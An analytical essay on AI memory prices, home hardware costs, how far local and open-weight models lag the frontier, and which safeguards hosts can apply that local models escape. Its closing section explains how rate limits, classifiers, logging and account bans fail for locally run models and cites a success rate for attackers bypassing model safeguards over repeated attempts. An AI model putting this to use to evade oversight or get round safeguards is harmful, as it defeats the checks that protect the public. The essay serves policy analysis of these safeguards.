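According to Patel, one rack of NVIDIA's GB300 servers holds 20 TB of HBM and 17 TB of LPDDR5X, the low-power memory also used in thin laptops and Framework's desktop. That much LPDDR5X would be enough for a thousand laptops, or about 130 desktops with 128 GB each. A large AI data centre has thousands of racks.

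Data-centre owners can also outbid people buying computers. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, estimates that memory and storage chips will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Gartner (2026), another research firm, expects the memory industry's revenue to rise from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026.

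Most of that is higher prices. TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026) found in April that the cost of making each bit of DRAM was still falling while selling prices rose in every product category. For now, manufacturers are keeping the savings rather than passing them on to buyers.

The three memory makers can't expand output quickly. Patel notes that repeated gluts have made them wary of spending billions on factories that might open during a slump. TrendForce expects plants due in 2027 to add little before 2028, because manufacturers have to finish the buildings, install the equipment and then wait through a long production cycle. Moving production to HBM also reduces total memory output, because HBM takes considerably more silicon per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM.

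### What analysts expect in 2027 and 2028

Large buyers negotiate DRAM contract prices each quarter, and TrendForce publishes forecasts of them. It expected a rise of 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) forecast a further rise of 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026. At the midpoints of both forecasts, prices would reach 2.8 times their level in the third quarter of 2025.

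Price growth has slowed since. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast rises of 13–18% for the third quarter, partly because PC and phone makers could afford little more. For the fourth quarter the firm expected 10–15%. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's estimates for 2027 as 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. Together, these rises would leave prices 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Prices that headlines describe as stabilising in 2027 would therefore still be very high.

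TrendForce expects memory prices to start falling in 2028. The Japanese site すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) reports that contract prices would drop across all products from the first quarter if growth in server shipments slows while supply keeps increasing. The forecast therefore depends a good deal on how long the AI building boom lasts.

Memory manufacturers expect the shortage to end later than TrendForce does (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). The head of Team Group, which makes memory modules, expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and prices not to fall at all, according to Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point*. Sellers benefit when customers believe they should buy now, so their warnings are somewhat less reliable. But Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*,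 cites industry sources who expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30–50% less over the next two to three quarters. If they are right, price growth slows in late 2026 because buyers can't pay more, while the shortage gets worse.

The consultancy Sigmaintell, however, expects the gap between memory supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and sees a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*).

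None of these forecasts deserves much confidence. A month into the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce raised its estimate for that quarter from 55–60% to 90–95%. Framework planned for a moderate rise in the cost of one type of laptop memory between the second and third quarters, but its supplier more than doubled the price.

Prices could also fall a long way once they start falling. TechInsights projects operating profits of $1.6 trillion on DRAM revenue of $2 trillion over 2026–2028, so costs would be only about a fifth of revenue, and manufacturers could cut prices by more than half and still make money. New factories are opening and the industry has a history of gluts, so a crash around 2028 or 2029 seems quite possible. A 128 GB desktop could then cost less than it did in 2025. For now, retail prices are still rising each month. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) put the average American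 price of a 32 GB desktop memory kit at about $675 in late November, or $21 per gigabyte. Framework charged about $10 per gigabyte for laptop modules in December 2025.

### Memory on gaming cards was growing slowly anyway

Before the shortage interrupted the trend, memory on consumer graphics cards was getting cheaper, but more slowly than people tend to assume. NVIDIA's top gaming card had 24 GB in both 2020 and 2022, and 32 GB in 2025. The three cards launched at $1,499, $1,599 and $1,999, or $62, $67 and $62 per gigabyte. After inflation, the price per gigabyte fell by roughly a fifth in about five years. The newest card also runs models much faster, but the size of model that fits grew by only a third.

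NVIDIA probably has little reason to change this, since it sells cards with more memory to businesses for much more money. The bigger improvement for local models came from desktops with unified memory. In early 2025, Framework's desktop cost a quarter as much per gigabyte of memory as the gaming card, though its memory had far less bandwidth.

To judge roughly how much the shortage has slowed the spread of strong local models, we can compare it with how quickly models become more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) uses historical prices for hosted models to calculate the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. For the models that offered the best value, this cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and October 2025. To separate the effect of better algorithms from those of increased competition and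 cheaper chips, the paper looks only at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any company can host them, and then divides out the fall in hardware prices. The estimated fall from better algorithms alone is about a factor of 3 per year.

Framework's price rose by a factor of 1.7 in 17 months. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 per year, they make up for that increase in about six months. This understates the delay for local models, because the estimate of algorithmic progress concerns the cost of computing, and a mixture-of-experts design can greatly reduce computing without needing less memory. Even so, a delay of six months to a year looks more plausible than one of several years. A $3,500 machine bought in late 2026 can run much better models than a $2,000 machine bought in 2025 could run at the time.

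### Who owns a machine like this?

Most people own a device from the bottom tier. Ackerman (2026) writes in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* that most consumer laptops have 8 or 16 GB of memory, and higher-end gaming laptops have 32 GB. Manufacturers ship roughly 1.2 billion phones and somewhat more than 250 million PCs a year, so billions of devices can run a small model.

Gaming cards with 24 GB or more are rare by comparison. In Valve's monthly survey of computers used on Steam, its online games shop, only a few percent of users have had such a card in recent years. Steam has well over 100 million monthly users, which suggests that a few million people have one. Desktops with 128 GB must be scarcer still. Framework's log records large orders from businesses as well as sales to individuals, so some of these desktops are in offices.

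Entry-level computers probably won't get more memory for a while because of the shortage, and buyers who hoped their next computer would have twice the memory may get the same amount as before. In July 2026 Framework ran short of 64 GB modules for one of its laptops, so it changed later orders to 32 GB and some 32 GB orders to 16 GB. It still sells an entry-level laptop with 8 GB, and it raised the price in November.

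High prices don't affect machines that people already own, though. A gaming card from 2020 has enough memory for the 17 GB version of Qwen3.8 27B, which came out six years later. The risk of misuse also depends less on what the average household can afford than on whether someone with bad intentions can find $3,500, and many people can. A shortage therefore reduces the number of people who run strong models at home but does little to stop any particular person.

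### Why a host can charge less per token

Letting someone else run the model is still cheaper for most people, mainly because a host can serve many users at once.

A chip spends most of its time on each token reading the weights. If eight users are waiting, the chip can read each weight once and apply it to all eight conversations, which engineers call batching. It then writes eight tokens in little more time than it would take to write one.

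The effect is visible even on small machines. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) compares tests by StorageReview, a hardware reviewer, of a 4-bit version of the model on four desktops:

| Machine | One request | Eight requests, total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C | 19.8 tokens per second | 35.4 | 1.8 times |
| ASUS ProArt GR1X | 13.1 | 40.0 | 3.1 times |
| MSI EdgeMesa N | 13.0 | 39.8 | 3.1 times |
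| Dell Pro Precision, 64 GB | 11.0 | 35.3 | 3.2 times |

The tests used different operating systems and software, so small differences between machines mean little. The gain on each machine from serving eight users at once is more reliable. It stays below eightfold because the chip still has to read each user's working memory separately, and because the arithmetic starts to add time. Each user also waits longer, getting 5 tokens per second on the ASUS.

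Data-centre chips have the memory and computing power to batch far more requests than this. Large hosts have a further advantage with mixture-of-experts models. With only eight users, the tokens mostly need different experts, so the chip has to read many more weights and batching saves less. With hundreds of users, several tokens need each expert at once, so the chip can read that expert's weights once for all of them.

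A host also keeps its machines busy, whereas a home computer is idle for most of the day. The Corsair costs $3,999.99. Suppose it lasts three years, draws 300 watts when working, and electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a single user, the cost of a million written tokens depends almost entirely on how much that person writes:

| Hours of writing per day | Tokens in three years | Cost per million |
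|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 million | $52 |
| 8 | 620 million | $7.10 |
| 24 | 1.9 billion | $2.90 |

Hosts have usually charged between a few tens of cents and a few dollars per million output tokens for open-weight models about this size. A home machine's cost per million tokens falls to near the top of that range only if it runs day and night.

Ackerman says a Claude or ChatGPT plan usually costs $20 to $200 a month. The price of the Corsair would cover almost 17 years of the cheapest plan or 20 months of the most expensive, and either plan gives access to stronger models than the Corsair can run. Ackerman still sees reasons to buy the machine, because subscriptions may get more expensive or allow less use, and because private data stays on the machine.

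Hosting is cheaper for ordinary use, so most people will probably stay with hosts, which can at least apply safeguards. The people willing to pay more for a local machine are those who care most about privacy, reliability or freedom from restrictions. Nearly all of them have legitimate reasons, but the group will also include anyone who wants to avoid a host's checks.

### A 100-million-token job

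The calculation is different for a person who already owns the machine and has one big task, such as an agent run of 100 million tokens, the length the UK AI Security Institute has used in a cyber evaluation. The Corsair would need 58 days to write that many tokens at 19.8 tokens per second, but the run would take far less time because an agent reads far more than it writes, and the machine reads faster than it writes.

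An agent reads the record of what it has done so far, writes a short command, gets the result, and reads the record again with the result added. Reading is much faster than writing because the model can process thousands of tokens of existing text together, using each weight for all of them, just as a host uses each weight for many users at once. When writing, the model has to finish one token before it can start the next.

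Suppose 95 million of the tokens are read and 5 million are written, and the machine reads 500 tokens per second. Suppose also that a host charges $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written, with a 90% discount on text it has already processed. These are round numbers for illustration, except for the writing speed, which was measured.

| | Time at home | Electricity at home | Hosted price |
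|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 95 million tokens from scratch | 53 hours | $2.70 | $28.50 |
| Reading them when 90% are already in working memory | 5 hours | $0.30 | $5.40 |
| Writing 5 million tokens | 70 hours | $3.60 | $12.50 |

The middle row is the realistic one for most agents. The record at each step is nearly the same as at the step before, so software that keeps the earlier results in memory has to process only what is new. This way, the run takes about three days at home and uses less than $4 of electricity. The hosted run costs about $18. At 100 tokens per second, which is plausible for a hosted model, writing the output would take 14 hours.

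Long records would slow the run at home somewhat. StorageReview's comparison used prompts of about 8,000 tokens on at least two of its four machines, including the Corsair. With 64,000 tokens in working memory, the chip has to read about a fifth more for every token it writes, which would increase the 70 hours to about 86. An owner can offset some of that by running several attempts in parallel. Eight at a time would cut the 70 hours to 39, if the working memory for all of them fits.

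Three days' wear on a $4,000 machine adds roughly $11 if the owner counts it, which makes the two options cost almost the same. Either way, running costs are too small to discourage anyone. A person could do ten such runs a month at home for about $40 of electricity, with no host reading any of the billion tokens. The limits are the price of the machine, the person's patience, and how good a model the machine can hold.

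### Linking desktops to run the largest models

The largest open-weight models are still expensive to run at home. Kimi K3 needs 1.4 TB by the memory formula, which would take eleven 128 GB desktops with a total of 1,408 GB. At GMKtec's November price, they cost about $38,500 before any networking equipment.

That figure is a lower limit because it leaves only 8 GB for text and for eleven operating systems. The thirteen machines needed for the actual download would cost about $45,500. Thirteen Framework desktops would have cost $26,000 at the February 2025 launch price. Thirteen of the cheapest NVIDIA machines in stock would cost $78,000.

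The cluster would also be slow. In the simplest arrangement, each machine holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. For a single user, only one machine works at a time, so adding machines increases memory but not speed. Kimi K3 reads about 52 GB per token, and Voltgrid News gives the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's GB10 desktop chip as 273 GB per second. That allows at most about 5 tokens per second, before any network delay. At that rate, writing the 5 million tokens of the job above would take nearly 12 days. Splitting every layer across all the machines would let them work at the same time, but they would have to exchange results constantly, which would require much faster network equipment.

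Linking several machines together is getting easier. Ackerman mentions PAIR, NVIDIA software that pools the computing power of machines on a network. In July 2026, Framework previewed a desktop with 192 GB of memory and a slot for a fast network card. One of these desktops can hold the 284B DeepSeek V4 Flash, and nine could hold Kimi K3. Framework has warned that the desktop will cost substantially more than the 128 GB version.

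$45,500 is not a large sum for a company or a criminal group, and renting a server for a few days would cost far less. One person at home would be spending about the price of a new car on hardware that runs a model at roughly the speed of someone reading aloud.

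## How far behind the frontier are models that fit on a consumer device?

A person who spends several thousand dollars on a machine for local AI still gets a weaker model than a host provides for $20 a month. The size of that gap matters for safety because new capabilities usually appear first in closed models. Safeguards that only a host can enforce cover everyone who uses a new capability until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The time between the two releases, called the capability lag, is roughly how long that coverage lasts.

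The open-weight lag is the time it takes for a downloadable model of any size to catch up with the frontier, and organisations with their own servers have to wait only that long. Individuals are affected more by the local lag, which lasts until a model that fits on one consumer device catches up.

Researchers measure the lag by choosing a test and a score, then counting the days from when a closed model first reached that score to when an open-weight or local model did. If a closed model first scores 60 in January and the first open-weight model to score 60 comes out in May, the lag is four months.

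This method can only measure gaps that have already closed, so any estimate of how long today's best closed models will stay ahead is a forecast. It also counts from when the public gets access to the closed model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Outsiders can't misuse a model while it stays private, so this hidden lead doesn't reduce the protection.

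### The best open-weight models are a few months behind

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

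That figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Edwards and Emberson resampled the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it won in at least 5% of the resamples. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average rose to six months.

Raschka's more recent figure is about three months. It is based on the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

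The lag behind the frontier is smallest on the day a model is released and grows until the next good release. A developer who publishes a model every four months, each time two months behind the frontier, is four months behind on average. This probably explains much of the difference between Raschka's figures and Epoch's.

It's harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied one version of Artificial Analysis' main index to models of all ages and found that the lag fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to 3.4 months in June 2026. Epoch's estimates rose slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The trend is hard to measure partly because old models score near zero on tests hard enough for current ones, and small differences between such low scores mean little. SemiAnalysis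 therefore compares each generation of models on the tests that defined the frontier at the time.

Another measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate falls to half. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can manage tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). According to Mozilla, either kind of model is adequate for tasks under eight hours, and closed models are the first to manage tasks of 8 to 12 hours.

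All of these figures may be too low, because developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions similar to those in public tests. A May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily see. Some of that difference could come from how the models were hosted. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should.

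In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index so that 60% of it used private questions or answers, and the gap between the best closed and best open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12. Tuning to public tests may explain part of the change, but harder tests may also spread models further apart.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that leaving out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models. But it changed the estimated annual decline in quality-adjusted AI prices by 0.49 log points, which is large next to the main estimate of 0.73. Estimates of the lag have the same weakness, because they depend on the distance between scores as well as their order. Three to six months is therefore a fair estimate for the kinds of tasks in public benchmarks, but the lag on unfamiliar work could be nearly twice as long.

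### Cyber skills lag by about half a year

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Dangerous skills matter most for safeguards, and of these, researchers have measured cybersecurity in the most detail.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier in cyber skills by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models from January to September 2025. The newer estimate comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding flaws in software, taking apart a program or breaking cryptography. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest 8 require an expert with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task and up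 to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at every difficulty level as the best closed models from four months earlier.

The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where the model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Models had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

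How far DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the frontier depended heavily on the type of test. On the narrow tasks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in cyber skills even at release. A model can evidently have many of the individual skills and still be poor at combining them.

The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a cyber skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks are also easier to attack than well-defended real ones, since nobody is watching for intruders and setting off an alarm has no consequences. On the other hand, the institute didn't try especially hard to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.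 They were also cheaper to use, with a full-length network run costing an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Claude model.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, similarly found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber skills when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3, based on a version of the ECI for cyber skills.

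In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the UK institute had seen. The institute warned that its July figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match them. The October result came from different tests, but it doesn't suggest that the lag is still shrinking.

The institute describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses and fix them before attackers have similar models without safeguards. Half a year is much more useful to a software company that can ship a fix in days than to a hospital or factory that replaces its equipment once a decade.

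These results apply to groups with a server. According to *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, so it needs about 370 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. In practice, that takes four linked desktops with 128 GB each. The cyber lag must be longer for a model that fits on one gaming card, but neither institute has published a figure for it.

### What one gaming card can run

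Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured the local lag in August 2025. For the consumer device, they used the best gaming card of each period, first NVIDIA's RTX 4090 with 24 GB of memory and then the RTX 5090 with 32 GB. They assumed 4-bit weights, a text of 8,000 tokens and some memory for other software, which limited the model to 28 billion parameters on the older card and 40 billion on the newer one. Somala and Emberson drew one trend line through the scores of the best frontier models and another through the scores of the best small models, then calculated the average time between the lines.

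| Test | What it measures | Average local lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score on several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad, difficult multiple-choice exam | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous answers | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest in the votes, the only test without an answer key. This fits Epoch's warning that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the benchmarks suggest. However, small models were also catching up in the votes, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

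Qwen3.8 27B, the August 2026 model that fits on a 24 GB card at 4 bits, allows a rough update of this estimate. It scored 89.9 on GPQA Diamond in ISTA-DASLab's tests, and the highest score by a closed model in Epoch's data from a year earlier was 87. So on this test the local lag was about a year at most. GPQA Diamond can't give a closer estimate because so many models now score near the top, which is why Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its index in September.

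The index itself gives a closer estimate, but the version matters. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives the model a score of 52 on version 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) shows that DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored 52 in April, but on an earlier version. The top score that April was 60, for GPT-5.5. The newer Claude Fable 5 scored the same 60 in yaroslavvb's June data, after the index moved to version 4.1. Scores from April and August therefore can't be compared directly.

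GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1, the closest available match for 4.1.1. The first closed model to reach that level was GPT-5.4, released on 5 March 2026. If GPT-5.4 would also reach 52 on version 4.1.1, Qwen3.8 27B was five to six months behind when it came out. If not, the next candidate is GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, which would make the lag three to four months. A one-point difference between versions would be enough to change the estimate from one range to the other.

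This is a release-day figure for a single model, so it should be lower than Epoch's average. If no better model of this size had come out since August, the local lag had grown to between seven and nine months by early December.

Epoch's own index, the ECI, gives a longer lag for an earlier small model. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35B mixture-of-experts model, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 147.3, so the lag was at least ten months. Qwen's score is quite uncertain, with a range from 141 to 151. Six months to a year still looks like the best estimate of the local lag on general tests, about the same as in 2025. The frontier has advanced a lot since then, so small models have had to improve quickly to stay the same distance behind.

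A gaming card can also hold a larger model than Epoch assumed. Epoch set aside about 7 GB of working memory for 8,000 tokens, but Qwen3.8 27B needs roughly 0.6 GB. With 0.6 GB, Epoch's formula would allow about 50 billion parameters on a 32 GB card instead of 40 billion. Models that reason at length use up part of this saving because they write far more than 8,000 tokens.

### Do the scores flatter small models?

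Qwen3.8 27B used 160 million tokens to reach its score in Artificial Analysis' tests, compared with a median of 43 million. At the 20 tokens per second that StorageReview measured on a $4,000 desktop, generating that many tokens one request at a time would take three months. Hosted models also reason at length. Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. But a host can generate tokens much faster, and a home user who cuts the reasoning short to save time gets worse results than the score suggests.

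Small models also seem to fall further behind on long tasks, where a modest difference in reliability can have a large effect. In a 32-step task where every step has to succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 72% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 38%. Real agents can often notice and correct a mistake, so the effect is usually smaller, but it helps explain why two models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in how much they can do unsupervised.

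In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026), who runs a small software company, describes using Qwen3.6 27B, the predecessor of Qwen3.8 27B, on a workstation card. The model was useful enough that the card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis could not trust it to work unsupervised because it got stuck in endless loops and made things up. These faults were worst in versions compressed to fit a consumer card.

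Ellis also explains why the benchmarks had raised higher hopes. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, Qwen3.6 27B scored 77.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%. The local model therefore failed twice as often, though some people summarised the gap as local models being 12% behind. The problems also come from Python projects, whereas Ellis's company uses a different language to write software for many machines working together. Practice on similar public problems helps a model less with that kind of work.

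One user's complaint about an older model isn't enough to judge Qwen3.8 27B. But it is consistent with the UK institute's network results, and both suggest that the lag on long unsupervised work is longer than the six months to a year on general tests. Someone who supervises the model closely will notice less difference. This also applies to misuse. A local model may soon be good enough to help a skilled attacker with individual steps, well before it can run a whole attack for an unskilled one.

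### How fast small models improve

A paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* proposed a "densing law" for how quickly small models catch up with larger ones. A model's density is the size a reference model would need to get the same score, divided by the model's actual size, so a 10B model that does as well as a 20B reference model has a density of 2. According to Osman, the study covered 51 open-weight models and found that the highest density doubled about every three and a half months. The parameters needed for a given score therefore halved in the same time, or fell by a factor of about 11 per year.

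The study tested models before their final training for chat or agent work, on five older public benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. It doesn't show that reliability on long tasks improves at the same pace. The densing law's pace is also much faster than Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 3 per year, which concerns the cost of computing.

How small a model can be also depends on what people want from it. Osman says that a phone can now run a model as good as GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT in 2024, but he doesn't name the model or a test. Epoch's data make the claim plausible. In May 2024, GPT-4o scored 49 on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and 74 on MMLU-Pro, a broader exam. A year later, an 8B model from DeepSeek, whose weights take up about 4 GB at 4 bits, scored 61 and 74. A 4B model from Tencent also scored 61 on GPQA Diamond in August 2025,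 but only 52 on MMLU-Pro. Very small models seem to catch up sooner in reasoning than in general knowledge, much as heavily compressed models lose facts first.

For ordinary users, the share of questions a local model can handle may matter more than how far it is behind the frontier. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) used a million real chat and reasoning queries and found that the share local models could answer well rose from 23% in 2023 to 71% in 2025. It counted a model as local if it used at most 20 billion parameters per token, which includes some mixture-of-experts models too big for a gaming card. It also looked only at single questions with single answers, so it provides little evidence about agents. But most people's questions are of this kind, and a model a year behind the frontier can answer most of them.

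### When will today's frontier fit on a home machine?

In mid-2026, Osman, who runs a company that sells local AI systems, predicted that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would run on a single 32 GB gaming card by late 2027, and called the forecast conservative. By Artificial Analysis' index, it came true within about two months. GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, scored 51 in June, and Qwen3.8 27B, with 27 billion, scored 52 in August. The comparison is approximate because the index version changed slightly between the two scores.

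The densing law predicts that a reduction of that size takes about 17 months. It happened sooner partly because GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 40 billion parameters per token, not many more than Qwen3.8 27B. The other likely reason is that the index doesn't measure some of what GLM-5.2 does better, such as recalling facts or working for a long time without supervision.

The evidence for one of Osman's earlier predictions is mixed. He recalls predicting in December 2025 that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would run on a single workstation card, and says this happened by March. Opus 4.5 scores 149.9 on the ECI, while Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, two of the strongest open-weight models of that winter, score 148.2 and 146.6, and both are much too large for such a card. Some users may well have found a smaller model just as good for their own work.

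The different rates of progress imply very different dates for when consumer devices will match the frontier of December 2026, which Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Progress Index. Epoch's pattern implies a wait of 6 to 12 months, until between June and December 2027. Osman's original forecast has a gaming card reaching GPT-5.4's March 2026 level about 21 months later. The same delay would put today's frontier on a gaming card in about September 2028.

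Consumer devices could also catch up more slowly, after the largest open-weight models do. Suppose an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, matches Fable 5.2 in three to six months. A desktop with 128 GB can hold about 200 billion parameters at 4 bits and still have room for text, so the model would have to shrink by a factor of 14. That is 3.8 halvings, which would take 13 months at the densing law's pace. A 32 GB card requires a factor of 70, or about 21 months. If models shrink by a factor of 3 per year instead, each halving takes 7.6 months rather than 3.5.

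| Basis of the forecast | Memory it assumes | Today's frontier fits |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's local lag of 6 to 12 months | The best gaming card on sale, with 32 GB since 2025 | June to December 2027 |
| Osman's forecast, with the same delay | One 32 GB card | Autumn 2028 |
| Densing law, starting from 2.8T parameters | 128 GB desktop | Spring or summer 2028 |
| Densing law, starting from 2.8T parameters | One 32 GB card | Around the start of 2029 |
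| Factor of 3 per year, starting from 2.8T | 128 GB desktop | Second half of 2029 |
| Factor of 3 per year, starting from 2.8T | One 32 GB card | Early 2031 |

The dates in the lower rows are probably too late. They are based on the assumption that developers must shrink the largest model step by step, but developers train small models separately and often use larger ones to help teach them. The jump from GLM-5.2 to Qwen3.8 27B took a small fraction of the time this method predicts. Epoch's pattern has also held up reasonably well for a year. For the sort of work benchmarks measure, a model running on a gaming card will most likely match today's frontier by the end of 2027. For long unsupervised tasks, 2028 seems more likely, and the evidence for any date is thin.

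Doubling a machine's memory would bring these dates forward by only three and a half months at the densing law's pace, or seven and a half at the slower one. The machine could hold a model twice as large, so the size needed for a given capability would have to halve one fewer time. The memory shortage can therefore delay strong local models by the same amount for each doubling that buyers have to forgo.

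## Can anyone monitor or restrict the use of a local model?

The person who owns the machine can, and usually nobody else. A local model runs with "no API, no logging, no telemetry", as The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* puts it. (An API is the interface through which other programs send requests to a hosted model, and telemetry is usage data that a program sends back to its maker.)

How much it matters that local models lack a host's safeguards depends on the safeguard, because some work much better than others. Hosts also try to detect people who use a model's answers to copy it, and their success may affect how good local models become.

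### What each safeguard depends on

To check identity, a company needs accounts that it can connect to a person or an organisation. It can then offer different users different versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave everyone Fable, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It gave Mythos, without the cyber classifiers, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the next version of Mythos was still restricted to vetted partners. A developer that publishes its weights can't offer such tiers, because every downloader gets the version without classifiers. A download site can ask for a name first, but anyone who has the file can pass it on.

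Even hosts often know little about their users. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two of its models from foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Rate limits need a server that counts requests by account or key, and they mostly hinder people who need many attempts. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could get past models' safeguards about half the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would succeed about 7% of the time with one attempt, 19% with three and 97% with fifty. A host can therefore prevent many of these successes by stopping someone after a few failures, provided the person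 can't open another account. On a local machine, nobody counts failed attempts, and only the speed of the hardware limits use. A $4,000 desktop that writes 20 tokens per second can produce 1.7 million tokens a day.

Using a classifier requires control of the software around the model. A parent or an employer might well install one on a machine they own, but the owner of a machine can remove it. A good classifier also takes up memory. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic built the second stage of its system by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model. A 24 GB card filled by a 17 GB model and its working memory has no room for another large model, so even a user who wants this protection may have to accept a weaker form.

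Reviewing patterns across many conversations requires a log that someone other than the user can read. When a model runs locally, any log is on the user's disk, and police can read it only if they seize the computer before the user deletes it. A company also can't report these conversations to the authorities, because it doesn't see them.

A company can ban a user only if there is an account to close. Age checks usually depend on an account too, whether the company asks for a birth date, estimates age from how someone uses the service, or requires an identity document. A child running a downloaded model on a laptop faces none of these checks, though parental controls on the device might prevent the installation.

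Detecting attempts to copy a model requires examining logs from many accounts together, because copiers spread their requests across accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has little reason to look for such attempts, since anyone can download the model.

| Safeguard | What it needs | Closed and hosted | Open-weight, third-party host | Open-weight and local | Locked on-device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
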